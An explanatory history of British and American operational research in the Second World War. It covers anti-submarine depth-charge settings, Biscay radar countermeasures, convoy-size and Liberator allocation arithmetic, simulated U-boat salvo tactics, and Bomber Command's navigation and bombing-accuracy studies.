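A depth charge could sink a U-boat from anywhere in a patch about 190 feet long and 40 feet wide. For a stick of six charges with the typical errors they assumed, American analysts calculated that the wider spacing raised the chance of a kill from about 32 to 46 per cent when the aircraft flew along the length of the boat, because the patches still overlapped and the stick reached much further. When the aircraft crossed the boat from the side, gaps opened between the charges and the chance fell from about 32 to 25 per cent.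 The wider spacing therefore helped overall only if enough attacks came along the boat's track, which the command already encouraged. The Americans preferred a compromise of about 75 feet for all angles.

Practice also mattered. Between May and December 1943, bomb aimers who had dropped more than ten practice bombs in the previous month made good attacks 65 per cent of the time and bad ones 15 per cent. For those with less practice, the figures were 51 and 36 per cent. Squadrons that found time to practise may have been better run in other ways, so practice probably does not explain the whole difference.

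The operational research section misjudged low-level bombsights, spending much effort on one that failed and taking a pessimistic view in 1941 of the one that later succeeded. The successful sight produced about 35 per cent more kills than aiming by eye in its first 32 attacks, but the sample was too small to be conclusive.

### More flying from the same squadrons

Each sighting took hundreds of hours of flying, so the section asked how to get more hours from the command's existing aircraft. The RAF judged a squadron partly by its serviceability, the share of its aircraft ready to fly. But a squadron could keep nearly all its aircraft ready by hardly flying them, which would leave its mechanics with little to do. The RAF also assigned mechanics by the number of aircraft, although their work grew with the hours flown. A report of November 1942 argued that the command should decide how much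 flying it wanted and then plan maintenance to support it.

Cecil Gordon, a biologist in the section, supervised the work, and 502 Squadron, which flew Whitley bombers, tested the idea for five months. The squadron flew whenever the weather was fit, and the scientists added one flight a day until there was always an aircraft waiting for mechanics, so that the mechanics were never idle. One observer noted the state of every aircraft each half-hour. In three of the five months the squadron beat its previous record for flying per aircraft by 61 per cent, the equivalent of adding 12 aircraft to a squadron of 20.

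The section had changed little except the flying plan, so the plan probably produced most of the gain. A squadron that knows it is in an experiment may also work harder, and the two months without a record show that the gain was not automatic.

Some of the flying was wasted because aircraft could not find their convoys. In late 1941 only 75 per cent of escorting aircraft met them. The failure rate rose by about 8½ percentage points for every 100 miles from shore, and beyond 600 miles, where the danger was greatest, only 40 per cent succeeded. The section compared the positions given to crews with the convoy commodores' logs and found that the crews' positions were wrong by about 35 miles along the convoy's course and 15 across it. These errors accounted for only about a third of the failures on distant flights.

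The scientists recommended a wider search and, above all, the use of radio to find convoys. Commanders feared that a ship transmitting would give away the convoy, so in the preferred method the aircraft transmitted continuously, and the ship took a bearing and answered with one short signal. The method succeeded in only five of 14 early attempts. The section traced most failures to ordinary problems such as too few radio operators, wrong codes and signals that were never sent from shore. By the last four months of 1943, fewer than one in a hundred aircraft using this method missed their convoys.

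### The radar contest in the Bay of Biscay

From 1940 most U-boats sailed from ports on the west coast of France and had to cross the Bay of Biscay to reach the Atlantic. Aircraft from Britain could reach the Bay, so it was one of the few places where searching open water was worthwhile. U-boat crews responded by staying submerged during the day and surfacing at night to recharge their batteries.

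Coastal Command's aircraft carried 1.5-metre radar that could detect a surfaced boat in the dark at several miles. At about a mile the echo disappeared, and the crew had to find the boat by eye. Squadron Leader Humphrey Leigh, working outside official channels, built a searchlight to cover that last mile. Joubert at first preferred a rival design, then admitted his mistake. The Leigh Light went into regular use in June 1942. *The Radar Battle of the Bay of Biscay* (Lovell, 1945) describes how the sudden glare frightened U-boat crews into surfacing by day, when ordinary patrols found them.

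The Germans responded within three months with Metox, a receiver that picked up the radar's transmissions. The signal reaching the boat travels only one way, so it weakens with the square of the distance, while the echo returning to the aircraft weakens with the fourth power. Doubling the distance cuts the signal at the boat to a quarter and the echo at the aircraft to a sixteenth. A U-boat's crew could therefore detect an aircraft long before the aircraft could detect the boat.

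McCue (1990), in *U-Boats in the Bay of Biscay*, combined the Allied records of flying and sightings with the war diary of Admiral Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats. These are some of the monthly figures:

| Month | U-boat crossings | Flying hours | Sightings | Sightings per 1,000 hours | U-boats sunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1942 | 63 | 2,600 | 26 | 10.0 | 0 |
| September 1942 | 70 | 4,100 | 39 | 9.5 | 1 |
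| January 1943 | 87 | 3,130 | 10 | 3.2 | 0 |
| March 1943 | 119 | 4,600 | 42 | 9.1 | 1 |
| May 1943 | 112 | 5,350 | 98 | 18.3 | 7 |
| July 1943 | 77 | 8,700 | 81 | 9.3 | 13 |
| August 1943 | 43 | 7,000 | 7 | 1.0 | 5 |

By January 1943 the aircraft were finding a third as many boats per hour as in September, although more boats were crossing. The remedy was a wavelength that Metox could not receive. TRE, the British radar laboratory, was developing a 10-centimetre set for hunting submarines, but its bombing radar, H2S, would be ready months earlier. In the autumn of 1942 the authorities had diverted some H2S sets to Leigh Light aircraft. Two of these aircraft flew the first patrol on the night of 1 March 1943. On the 17th one detected a U-boat at nine miles, but the aircraft's searchlight jammed. The next night the same aircraft found another U-boat and attacked it on the surface.

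The U-boats again responded by surfacing in daylight, but the day patrols were now stronger. In April Dönitz ordered the boats to stay on the surface and fight with their guns, and from June they crossed in groups. From May to the first week of August, aircraft sank 28 boats and damaged 22. Dönitz then told the boats to stay submerged as much as possible, and they immediately became hard to find. McCue judges this the most effective German countermeasure of the contest. It needed no new equipment, but it slowed each crossing and left the boats less time to hunt ships.

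The Germans had recovered a 10-centimetre set from a crashed bomber soon after the British began using it, but they took about six months to connect it with their losses at sea. They first suspected infrared detectors, then the radio waves given off by Metox. A British prisoner encouraged this second mistake by telling his captors that aircraft homed in on Metox. An effective receiver for the new wavelength reached the boats in October. The British had already prepared a more powerful set to counter it. The operator could turn down the power as the aircraft approached, so that the signal in the U-boat's receiver stayed at the same strength and did not reveal the approach.

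British devices mostly arrived in spring and German ones in autumn, so the changing length of the day might have produced the same ups and downs. McCue found that daylight explained only about 14 per cent of the variation in how well the aircraft searched. After he removed the seasonal effect, the peaks and troughs still followed the new equipment and tactics.

The scientists' most useful work with radar was checking how it performed in service. Early in 1942 they compared the distances at which squadrons picked up targets, and found that 502 Squadron's sets were much worse than the others. Within six weeks the command had withdrawn the squadron, the only one properly trained for night work in the Bay of Biscay, to replace the equipment. The scientists also found that operators were at their best about 15 minutes into a watch and did poorly after 40 minutes. Watches had averaged well over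 an hour, and the command cut them to 45 minutes.

Theory from the radar laboratory predicted that higher aircraft would detect U-boats further away, and trials seemed to confirm it, so the Air Staff told crews to fly high. Some squadrons disagreed, and the section's records of real patrols supported them. Echoes from the waves spread as aircraft flew higher, while the range to the target grew much more slowly, so the 1.5-metre sets gained little above 2,000 feet.

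Williams predicted that the Bay offensive would be decisive, using a formula that related sightings to the density of U-boats and the area that aircraft searched. Others thought the offensive wasted aircraft that could have been bombing Germany or protecting convoys. In March 1943 Slessor decided to strengthen the patrols without taking aircraft from either task. The summer's results supported Williams's prediction, but night attacks never worked as well as he had expected, and he could not have known that Dönitz would order the U-boats to fight aircraft on the surface.

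### What raised the lethality

| Period | Lethality (per cent) | Attacks counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 2 to 3 | visible U-boats |
| Mid-1942 | about 6 | apparently all air attacks |
| End of 1942 | 7 | all air attacks |
| July to October 1943 | 30 | visible U-boats |
| 1944 | about 40 | visible U-boats |

The change in what was counted exaggerates the jump in lethality between 1942 and 1943, since an attack on a submerged boat rarely succeeded. But by the end of 1942 the command had both the 25-foot setting and Torpex, and lethality had risen less than threefold. It then rose at least fourfold again without any change in either. The depth setting therefore deserves less credit for the sinking of U-boats by aircraft than popular accounts give it.

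American results suggest that attacks also became more successful because more of them caught the U-boat on the surface. Between the second half of 1942 and the first seven months of 1943, the share of American attacks that sank or probably sank the U-boat rose from 5 to 15 per cent. The rate against fully surfaced boats hardly moved, from 24 to 23 per cent, but the share of attacks that caught the boat fully surfaced rose from 10 to 35 per cent. Applying the 1942 success rates to the 1943 mix of targets gives about 11 per cent, so the change in targets accounts for roughly six of the ten points. The samples are small, with only 17 attacks on fully surfaced boats in the 1942 period, and Coastal Command's experience may have differed. But the results fit the British experience, in which new radar surprised the boats at night and Dönitz then ordered them to stay on the surface by day.

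Better aim, wider sticks and more practice probably accounted for much of the rest of the improvement, but the effect of each change depended on the others. A well-aimed stick set for 100 feet would still have exploded harmlessly beneath a surfaced boat, and a 25-foot setting did little for a stick that landed 60 yards ahead. The shallow setting may therefore have been essential to the 40 per cent reached in 1944, even though it achieved little by itself in 1942.

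Codebreaking affected the figures too, because reading German signals could tell aircraft where to search. This produced more sightings and attacks but did not make a stick of charges more likely to hit. McCue suspects that codebreaking also distorted the scientists' data. In January 1942, when the British could read the U-boats' messages, aircraft in the Bay found boats almost three times as efficiently as in February, when they could not. The Allied estimate of the number of boats in the Bay that January was far too high, and McCue suggests that someone inflated it so that the analysts would not guess that the British were reading the messages. The efficiency figures rest on only five sightings in January and three in February, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in seven. McCue's suspicion is unproved, but scientists inside a headquarters could not assume that they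 had all the records.

The gains also depended on U-boats coming to the surface. Early in 1944 the Germans began fitting the *Schnorkel*, a tube that let a boat run its diesels while submerged. Radar could detect the tube from only about a third as far away as a surfaced boat, and hardly at all in rough seas. After the first week of the Normandy landings, nearly all of Coastal Command's targets had a *Schnorkel*, and kills fell sharply.

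## Convoy size and the allocation of long-range aircraft

From December 1941 Blackett gathered scientists at the Admiralty, the government department that ran the Royal Navy, to work on the Atlantic convoys. They soon went beyond tactics to ask how many merchant ships should sail together, and whether the RAF should send its longest-range bombers to Germany or over the ocean.

### Ships, escorts and the edge of a convoy

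A convoy was a block of merchant ships sailing in columns, with warships called escorts spread around its edge. According to McCue's *Blackett's War*, a review of Stephen Budiansky's history of the same name, the question of convoy size came up after the Navy asked Blackett for a statistical study of how well escorts and aircraft protected convoys. He noticed in the records that large and small convoys lost about the same number of ships, so a large one lost a smaller share. This contradicted naval doctrine. Before recommending larger convoys, he asked himself which size he would want his own children to cross the Atlantic in.

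Another analyst later worked out why larger convoys were safer. Merchant ships fill the area of a convoy, but escorts guard its edge. Merging four square convoys into one quadruples the area but only doubles the perimeter, so if all the escorts come too, each mile of perimeter has twice the protection. Blackett's group found that a U-boat's chance of getting through depended only on the number of escorts per mile, according to Fisher in *Numbers are Essential*. Once inside, it sank about as many ships from a small convoy as from a large one, because either gave it more targets than it could attack. Lloyd, MacKay and Price (2025), in *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack*, conclude that a ship in the merged convoy is twice as safe.

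That figure assumes the same number of U-boat attacks in both cases, but one large convoy is harder to find than four small ones. *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, a chapter by US Navy analysts, estimates that the distance at which a U-boat detected a convoy grew roughly with the cube root of the number of ships. If so, U-boats would find the merged convoy 1.6 times as often as each small one. With a quarter as many convoys to find, total contacts would fall to about 40 per cent of their number with four convoys. If each contact brought the same number of U-boats and half as many of them got through, total losses would fall to about a fifth of those with four convoys.

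The same analysts studied 114 convoys that crossed part of the western North Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943. The last column here shows the convoys' losses divided by the midpoint of each size range.

| Merchant ships in convoy | Average escorts | Ships sunk per convoy | Approximate loss per ship (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 29 | 6.5 | 0.9 | 4.6 |
| 30 to 49 | 6.4 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
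| 50 to 69 | 6.8 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

These figures support the recommendation better than they support the theory behind it. The largest convoys had about three times as many ships as the smallest but almost the same number of escorts, so each escort had about 70 per cent more perimeter to guard. If escort density alone decided how many U-boats got through, the largest convoys should have lost about 70 per cent more ships per convoy, but they lost only about 10 per cent more. As the analysts admit, the numbers are small enough that chance could hide a real difference. The evidence that escorts mattered was clearer. In pack attacks of 1941 and 1942, each U-boat present sank an average of 0.88 ships when the convoy had one to four escorts, 0.75 with five to nine and 0.34 with ten to fifteen.

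The Navy had a mathematical study of convoy defence a generation earlier. Waters (2023), in *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945*, recalls finding it in the Admiralty's vaults after the Second World War. Lieutenant-Commander Appleyard, an electrical engineer in the naval reserve, had written it. The Admiralty printed it early in 1918 but ignored it, even though Appleyard was a serving officer.

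### Philip Morse's group in the US Navy

In 1942 the US Navy set up its own Anti-Submarine Warfare Operations Research Group under the physicist Philip Morse. Officers showed the scientists a room full of reports on submarine actions, but the scientists said they wanted to think about the problem before reading, and they spent a week working out a theory of submarine search from first principles. McCue sees this as a general difference from the British, who looked for regularities in the records and explained them later, if at all. The American chapter on convoys also begins with theory. For ships in 30-ship convoys, the analysts expected a tenth as many contacts as for ships sailing alone, half as many successful approaches and twice as many sinkings per salvo, and therefore a tenth of the losses. The actual figure in early 1942 was a fifth, with losses of 4 per cent a month in convoy against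 20 per cent for ships sailing alone. The analysts suggested that each U-boat that found a convoy had called in one more on average, which is close to what American submarines achieved when they hunted in groups. According to Lloyd and colleagues, the American group worked on search, attack and equipment but does not seem to have studied tactics for a whole battle. McCue found that in both countries the scientists' best questions were ones they had found for themselves.

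### When the Navy changed its policy

Large convoys passed signals slowly from ship to ship, crowded harbours, and made ships wait longer for the next sailing. The American analysts gave the example of a ship that spends 10 days at sea and 15 in port. If larger convoys kept it in port for 20 days, each round trip would take 20 per cent longer and the ship would carry about a sixth less cargo over a year. Merging convoys had to save enough ships to make up for the lost cargo. The analysts recommended large convoys where the danger from submarines was fairly great. They compared 30-ship and 90-ship convoys that shared the same total of escorts and flying hours, and estimated that a ship in the larger convoy ran about a tenth of the risk. Much of that reduction in risk came from having fewer convoys for the same aircraft to cover.

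According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, new orders on convoy size came out in the spring of 1943 after "some weeks of earnest argument", and convoys of up to a hundred ships followed. The change was less abrupt than this suggests. The 94 convoys on the main North Atlantic routes between August 1942 and January 1943 averaged 39 ships, but a convoy that U-boats attacked in early February already had 63.

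The Navy was also short of escorts. About 75 covered the North Atlantic route in March 1943, and their commander, Admiral Max Horton, complained of "too few ships, all too hard worked". Doubling the size of every convoy at the same density would halve the number of convoys but require 1.4 times as many escorts for each, which would free about 22 of the 75. The six support groups that the Navy formed that spring to reinforce threatened convoys had nearly the same number of ships in total, averaging about four each.

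Most of the ships for those groups came from elsewhere, including fifteen destroyers that the Navy released by suspending the convoys to Arctic Russia. But Fisher notes that changing the intervals between convoys helped the Navy increase its mid-ocean escort groups from ten to twelve. The Navy probably changed its policy when it did largely because it was short of escorts, while Blackett's figures gave it reason to think larger convoys were safe.

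McCue writes that losses then fell dramatically. Nobody can say how much of the fall came from convoy size, because support groups, escort carriers (small aircraft carriers that sailed with convoys) and more Liberators arrived in the same few weeks. Support groups reinforced twenty of the twenty-two convoys that sailed between 6 April and 19 May.

### What one Liberator could save

Aircraft from Iceland, Britain and Newfoundland could hardly reach a region in the middle of the Atlantic known as the air gap. Patrolling it took a range of up to 800 miles from base, according to *Battle of the Atlantic, the "Air Gap" and Liberators*, and Canada's longest-ranged aircraft, the Catalina flying boat, could reach about 600. The American four-engined Liberator could cover the gap after modification, but in February 1943 Coastal Command had only one squadron of these very-long-range aircraft. The RAF's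 bombing campaign against Germany was competing for heavy bombers.

Blackett put the choice in terms of a single aircraft. His paper went to the Cabinet's Anti-U-boat Warfare Committee for its meeting of 5 February, and MacKay (2023), in *Slide-Rule Strategy*, sets out the arithmetic:

- Convoys without air cover lost 75 ships in 43 days, or 1.74 a day.
- Convoys with air cover lost 24 ships in 38 days, or 0.63 a day, so air cover saved about 1.1 ships a day.
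- Aircraft flew 147 sorties over those 38 days, or 3.9 a day, so it took 3.9 ÷ 1.1 = 3.5 sorties to save one ship.
- A Liberator over the Atlantic lasted about 45 sorties, so in its lifetime it would save 45 ÷ 3.5, or about 13 ships.

A Liberator would also sink U-boats. The 147 sorties had led to 43 attacks, and about 8 per cent of attacks sank the boat, so 45 sorties would sink 45 × (43 ÷ 147) × 0.08, or about one. Blackett estimated that each U-boat sunk saved about three ships, which brought the total to 16 ships for each Liberator, though MacKay has not found the source of the three-ship figure. Over Germany, the same aircraft might last 20 sorties.

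The calculation treats the days with and without air cover as if they were otherwise alike, but they were not assigned at random. A convoy had air cover when it was near enough to an airfield, and Dönitz placed his U-boats in the gap because aircraft rarely reached it. The American analysts published nearly the same figures, with 23 ships instead of 24, and were "quite confident" in the comparison because both sets of days came from the same convoys in the same months. They also recorded an average of 4.9 U-boats in contact on days with air cover and 5.5 on days without. If losses rise in proportion to the number of U-boats, that difference accounts for about 0.2 of the 1.1 ships a day, and a Liberator saves about 11 ships instead of 13.

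Chance matters more, because even if each sinking were an independent event, the true saving could easily lie anywhere from 0.6 to 1.6 ships a day, or from about 7 to 18 ships per aircraft. Sinkings actually came in clusters, which should make the range wider still. One U-boat captain, Siegfried von Forstner, sank six ships from a single convoy in two attacks.

The American table covers only days when U-boats were known to be in contact with the convoy, and Blackett's figures evidently come from the same days. His calculation therefore assumes that a Liberator spends all 45 sorties over threatened convoys. Some sorties would go to convoys that no U-boat had found, and as Coastal Command's scientists knew, others would miss their convoy altogether. If half the sorties were wasted in these ways, the estimate would fall to six or seven ships saved by protection. The choice of days also causes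 an error in the other direction. Aircraft often forced U-boats to dive and lose touch with a convoy, and days when every U-boat lost touch would drop out of the table, even though aircraft were most effective on those days.

There was also a limit to how many ships extra Liberators could save. Covering all 43 unprotected days would have saved about 47 ships, and adding more aircraft on those days could not have raised that total, even though Blackett credited each Liberator with saving 16 ships. Saving 47 ships would still have mattered, since U-boats sank 117 ships from the main North Atlantic convoys in the six months from August 1942. The calculation was good evidence for sending a few more squadrons to the air gap, and would have been even if the true value of a Liberator had been half of Blackett's figure.

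### The reply from Bomber Command

Opponents in Whitehall dismissed the paper as "slide rule strategy", a reference to the instrument that engineers used for quick calculations. Blackett complained of "an allergy to arithmetic". The naval and air staffs nevertheless accepted enough of his reasoning to ask again for more aircraft. *Closing the Mid-Atlantic Air Gap* describes a dispute between Coastal Command and the Admiralty on one side and Bomber Command, the Air Ministry and Churchill on the other.

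Sir Arthur Harris, answering for Bomber Command, wrote that the share of U-boat successes the proposals would prevent seemed to him "so small as to be negligible" because there were so many U-boats. MacKay calls Harris's paper tendentious and fallacious, and points out that it gave no figures that anyone could check. The number of U-boats was also irrelevant if they could do little where aircraft were present.

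Harris was also right about the navy's request to bomb the U-boat bases on the French coast. In January he had protested that the raids would not help the convoys. Roskill's *The Battle of the Atlantic*, a chapter of the official history of the war at sea, records 3,568 sorties against those bases between January and May 1943. The Allies lost 98 aircraft, and no bomb penetrated a submarine shelter at any time in the war. Blackett's analysis also found the shelters a useless target.

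In January the Allied chiefs of staff had recommended 80 very-long-range aircraft for the air gap, but deliveries lagged. At the end of March, after disastrous convoy losses, President Roosevelt asked where the US Navy's Liberators had been, and an Allied board reported that no very-long-range aircraft were based west of Iceland. The Americans then agreed to provide 255 Liberators for the North Atlantic, 120 of them from British allocations. McCue thinks that Blackett's analyses did not overcome the politics, and that the Allies reached something close to the right answer only because the United States insisted on how its bombers should be used. The dates fit this view, since almost two months passed between Blackett's paper and the agreement.

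The aircraft arrived slowly. Fisher counts 18 very-long-range Liberators in Iceland and Northern Ireland in mid-March, 27 in mid-April and 35 in mid-May, and national and service rivalries kept them out of Newfoundland until the summer. Even so, air cover had a large effect. According to Roskill, in the first five months of 1943 U-boats sank only two ships in Atlantic convoys while an anti-submarine aircraft was present. This count is narrower than Blackett's, which included the night after each covered day, when U-boats often caught up. Roskill thought that if Britain had lost the Atlantic battle that spring, historians would have blamed the lack of two more squadrons.

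Slessor, the head of Coastal Command, was ambivalent about such calculations. He later wrote that nobody could forecast a battle "by doing sums", but according to Weapons and Warfare his foreword to Waddington's book on the command's scientists had praised "strategy by slide-rule".

### Firing at the whole convoy

The perimeter argument for large convoys assumed that a U-boat would try to get inside one. The best German captains, whom propaganda celebrated as aces, did this by slipping past the escorts on the surface at night, then fired at single ships from close range. U-boats gathered in packs but attacked individually. Lloyd and colleagues ask what would have happened if a pack had stayed outside, lined up on both flanks and fired long-range torpedoes at the convoy as a whole. The British called this "browning", a shooting term for firing into a group without aiming at a particular target.

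A convoy with four times as many ships is about twice as deep when seen from the side, so a torpedo crossing it has about twice the chance of hitting a ship. The escorts make no difference because the U-boats never have to pass them. The merged convoy would lose twice as many ships as a small one to the same number of torpedoes, whereas under the aces' tactics the merger halved the losses from a given number of attacks.

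But U-boats would still have had to find the convoy. If the merged convoy had 40 per cent as many contacts as four small ones and twice as many sinkings per contact, it would lose about 80 per cent as many ships. Salvoes would have invalidated the argument about escorts and removed most of the benefit of large convoys, but on these rough figures they would not have made small convoys safer overall. Lloyd and colleagues expect that a return to small convoys and ships sailing alone would have led to much worse losses.

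Admiralty staff had seen the danger before Blackett's group existed. A paper of September 1940 estimated that a U-boat firing from about 8,000 yards at the centre of a 45-ship convoy had a 70 to 95 per cent chance of a hit, depending on the angle. A later paper from the operational research directorate proposed that U-boats attack in flotillas under a commander on the spot. Its unnamed author saw that the Germans were losing their experienced captains, and that a simple order to fire together would make the remaining captains more effective.

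To test the idea, Lloyd and colleagues wrote a computer simulation of two convoy battles. SC107, in November 1942, had 42 merchant ships and six escorts when the main attack began. TM1, in January 1943, had nine tankers and four escorts. They first reproduced the real attacks from the recorded position, time and target of each shot, adjusting the model until it matched the outcome. Then they replaced the real pack with two flotillas of eight U-boats, one on each side of the convoy, with each boat firing four torpedoes at the centre within about a minute. The torpedoes strayed at random by amounts taken from a post-war study of German accuracy. Ships sank after one to four hits depending on their cargo, and a ship still afloat shielded those behind it. They ran this salvo attack 100 times at each of a range of angles. In the thesis behind the model, *Tactics and Operational Research in the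 Battle of the Atlantic in WWII*, Lloyd (2021) also varied the torpedo errors, the range, the spacing of the ships and the size of the convoy.

| SC107 | U-boats present | Torpedoes fired | Ships sunk | Ships sunk per U-boat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real attacks, over four days | 14 | 32 | 15 | 1.07 |
| Simulated salvo | 16 | 64 | 29 | 1.81 |

The salvo sank about 70 per cent more ships per U-boat. It sank most or all of the tankers in TM1, much as the real pack had sunk seven of the nine. Zigzagging would not have saved a large convoy, since even a sharp turn just after the U-boats fired would have cut the chance of a hit by only about 1 per cent.

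The simulated pack's gain against SC107 came from firing more torpedoes, four for each U-boat present compared with 2.3 in the real attacks. A torpedo was about as likely to sink a ship in either case. Part of the difference arises because three of the 14 real boats never fired, while every simulated boat reached its place and fired on time. If the same share of the simulated boats had failed to fire, the advantage would shrink from 70 per cent to about a third. The model also assumes that the escorts would notice nothing before the U-boats fired. That is plausible for SC107, whose escorts had no radar that could reliably find a surfaced U-boat at night, but less so for convoys a few months later.

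The Germans could have fired at convoys from a distance. Their steam torpedo ran for 13,000 yards, far enough to cross a convoy, though the aces preferred an electric one that left no trail of bubbles and ran for 5,500 yards. Torpedoes were not scarce either. Lloyd and colleagues traced the patrols of ten U-boats that took 238 torpedoes to sea between November 1942 and June 1943. The boats fired 12 per cent of them, and another 47 per cent stayed unused aboard boats whose packs attacked convoys. But Dönitz insisted on directing the packs from shore, and in 1939 he had rejected the use of flotilla commanders at sea. German scientists studied torpedoes and decoys, but no one seems to have found a German analysis of how a whole pack should fight a convoy. Lloyd and colleagues add that a navy devoted to individual heroes would have seen firing from a distance as cowardice.

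They expect that Allied escorts, aircraft and radar would still have defeated the U-boats by late 1943 if Germany had used salvoes, but after heavier losses and with less fuel in Britain for the invasion of France.

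## Bombing and battlefield studies and the limits of embedded advice

The scientists who worked on the U-boat war agreed with their commanders that the aim was to sink submarines and keep merchant ships afloat, and they argued mostly about the means. At Bomber Command, which raided Germany, the main doubt was about the aim itself, because nobody knew whether bombing cities could win the war. The command's scientists worked inside its headquarters, as Blackett had recommended, but did not study that question.

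### The Butt Report

In 1941 the RAF bombed Germany at night, because German fighters had shot down too many of its bombers by day. Navigators worked out their position from speed, heading and time, and crews reported on their return what they had attacked. Some aircraft carried cameras that photographed the ground as they bombed. Frederick Lindemann, Churchill's scientific adviser, who became Lord Cherwell that summer, told a young economist on his staff, David Bensusan-Butt, to check the crews' reports against about 650 of these photographs, taken on 100 raids between 2 June and 25 July.

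Butt finished on 18 August. Of the aircraft whose crews claimed to have attacked their target, about one in three had come within five miles of it. The figure was two in three over the French ports, one in four over Germany and one in ten over the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial district. With a new moon it was one in fifteen. A circle of that radius covers 78 square miles, so even a crew inside it could have bombed open fields. The Air Ministry's history gives an overall figure of about a quarter, which matches Butt's result for Germany alone.

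Sir Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, objected that the weather had been poor and that Butt had covered only a tenth of the command's sorties. The sample size was not a serious weakness, because with 650 photographs chance would rarely move a result of one in three by more than about four percentage points. The weather was a fairer objection, but three raids on Stettin that September went no better, with about 70 per cent of the successful photographs showing places more than four miles from the city's centre.

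### What Dickins's section improved

Bomber Command's operational research section began work in September 1941 under Basil Dickins, who had taken part in the Biggin Hill trials. By 1944 it had 48 scientific officers and 34 assistants, about three times the size of Coastal Command's section. Dickins could at any time see the commander-in-chief, who from February 1942 was Sir Arthur Harris.

The section soon traced the misses to poor navigation. In a sample of 178 sorties from 1941, 61 per cent of navigators had completed the flight without once fixing their position, and radio fixes were wrong by about 21 miles on average. The scientists helped test each new navigation aid, plan the training and measure the results on raids. They and the photographic interpreters also learned to use pictures that showed only fires. The interpreters made a mosaic of the fires in a burning city and matched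 each photograph to it, which sometimes let them work out the positions of as many as 500 aircraft from a single raid.

The first aid, Gee, let a navigator find his position using signals from ground transmitters. The second, Oboe, was far more accurate, but its ground stations could guide only a few aircraft at a time, so the RAF saw it as a way to hit small targets such as battleships. Dickins proposed that those few aircraft drop markers for the whole force to aim at. The section estimated that raids using Oboe in the first half of 1943 were at least three times as effective as earlier raids led by the target-marking Pathfinder force.

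| Period | Target | Measure | Result (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June to July 1941 | Germany | Crews claiming an attack who came within five miles | about 25 |
| August 1941 to February 1942 | Inland Germany except the Ruhr | Aircraft sent that attacked the target area | 23 |
| March to July 1942 | Inland Germany except the Ruhr | Aircraft sent that attacked the target area | 29 |
| August 1942 to January 1943 | Nine of 26 Pathfinder raids on Germany | Aircraft sent that attacked the target area | 41 |
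| From late 1944 | Distant German targets | Bombs within three miles of the aiming point | 95 |

The small rise in 1942 followed the introduction of Gee, but the season may also have contributed, since the figures compare spring and early summer with the previous winter. The 41 per cent figure overstates how well the force was doing because it covers only the nine Pathfinder raids that improved on earlier results. Results also varied by target. Berlin lay beyond Oboe's range, and on one raid there, according to the Government of Canada's *Crucible of War, 1939-1945*, only five of the 468 photographs that analysts could plot were within three miles of the aiming point. Still, the gain by late 1944 is far too large for differences in measurement to explain. Much of the credit belongs to the radar laboratory that built the aids, and to the Allied armies, whose advance let the RAF put Gee transmitters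 on the Continent.

The section also changed how the bombers flew. German controllers used radar to guide a fighter to one bomber at a time, so they had fewer chances to intercept bombers that crossed the defences together. After comparing losses on similar raids, the scientists recommended that at least 50 bombers an hour should reach the target on dark nights and 80 when the moon was high. The command was nervous about these rates but adopted them, and by the end of the war its rates were ten times higher.

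Bomber crews feared collisions. Before the first raid by 1,000 bombers, on Cologne in May 1942, Harris asked how many collisions to expect if they all crossed the city in an hour. Nobody had recorded one on earlier raids. The scientists reasoned that doubling the number of aircraft arriving per hour doubles both the number at risk and the number each might hit, so collisions rise with the square of the rate. From the number of raids without a collision, they worked out an upper limit of one an hour at Cologne, and one aircraft was lost to a collision during the raid.

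The fear of collisions persisted, and the section gave the problem to Freeman Dyson, a 19-year-old who joined in July 1943 and later became a famous physicist. In training over England, about three collisions destroyed the aircraft for every one they survived. In *A Failure of Intelligence*, Dyson (2006) recalls finding seven collisions over Germany that heavy bombers had survived. The same ratio implied 21 more in which both aircraft were lost, or 42 aircraft in 60,000 sorties. This was a loss rate of 0.07 per cent, against about 5 per cent from all causes. Other reports from the section put collision losses at 0.2 per cent at most, and on that evidence Harris ordered the bombers to fly closer together.

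Harris also accepted the section's finding that dodging anti-aircraft fire over the target did not make a bomber safer. He was slower to act on advice that affected the plan of a whole raid. Early in 1944, German fighters were flying inside the long streams of bombers, and the scientists recommended sending several smaller forces by separate routes. Headquarters did not do this until several raids had gone badly. The section was partly at fault, because its nightly reports had not mapped the German fighters' movements, and the Air Ministry's history concludes that this probably delayed an understanding of the losses.

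### The quarrel over German housing

The decision to bomb cities came from above Harris. On 14 February 1942 the Air Ministry directed the command to concentrate on the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers. On 30 March Cherwell sent Churchill a calculation in support of the policy, based on what German bombs had done to British towns:

- One ton of bombs on a built-up area destroyed 20 to 40 homes and left 100 to 200 people homeless.
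- A bomber would fly about 14 sorties in its lifetime with three tons each time, or about 40 tons in all.
- British factories would produce about 10,000 heavy bombers by the middle of 1943.
- If half of their total load, 200,000 tons, fell on built-up areas, it would make 20 to 40 million people homeless.

About 22 million Germans lived in the 58 largest towns, so Cherwell concluded that bombing could drive most of them from their homes.

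Tizard and Blackett, neither of whom worked for Harris, disputed Cherwell's arithmetic. According to the novelist and civil servant C. P. Snow, who made the quarrel famous in lectures at Harvard in 1960, Tizard thought the estimate five times too high and Blackett six times. Blackett's main objection was that Cherwell had assumed every bomber built by mid-1943 would have dropped its lifetime's load by then, though one delivered that June would hardly have begun. Cherwell's assumption about accuracy was also doubtful. Replacing his figure of a half with Butt's figure for Germany, a quarter, cuts the estimate to between 10 and 20 million, even if every one of those bombs hit a built-up area.

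Cherwell replied that he meant his figures only to show that bombing could do great damage. A fivefold error mattered, however, because it reduced the number of people made homeless to between four and eight million, which would have been a disaster for Germany but a much weaker reason to expect its defeat. Cherwell also assumed that people who lost their homes would lose the will to fight, yet the scientists who surveyed Birmingham and Hull after German raids had found no evidence of panic. Snow reports that the postwar bombing survey found Cherwell's estimate to be ten times too high.

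Snow admired Tizard, and his account overstates how far the dispute was a choice between bombing and not bombing. Tizard did not oppose bombing in principle, but he doubted that Britain could do enough of it soon enough to be decisive, and he wanted more aircraft for the war at sea. The Air Ministry had issued its directive six weeks before Cherwell wrote, so his paper strengthened an existing policy, which the critics' figures did not change.

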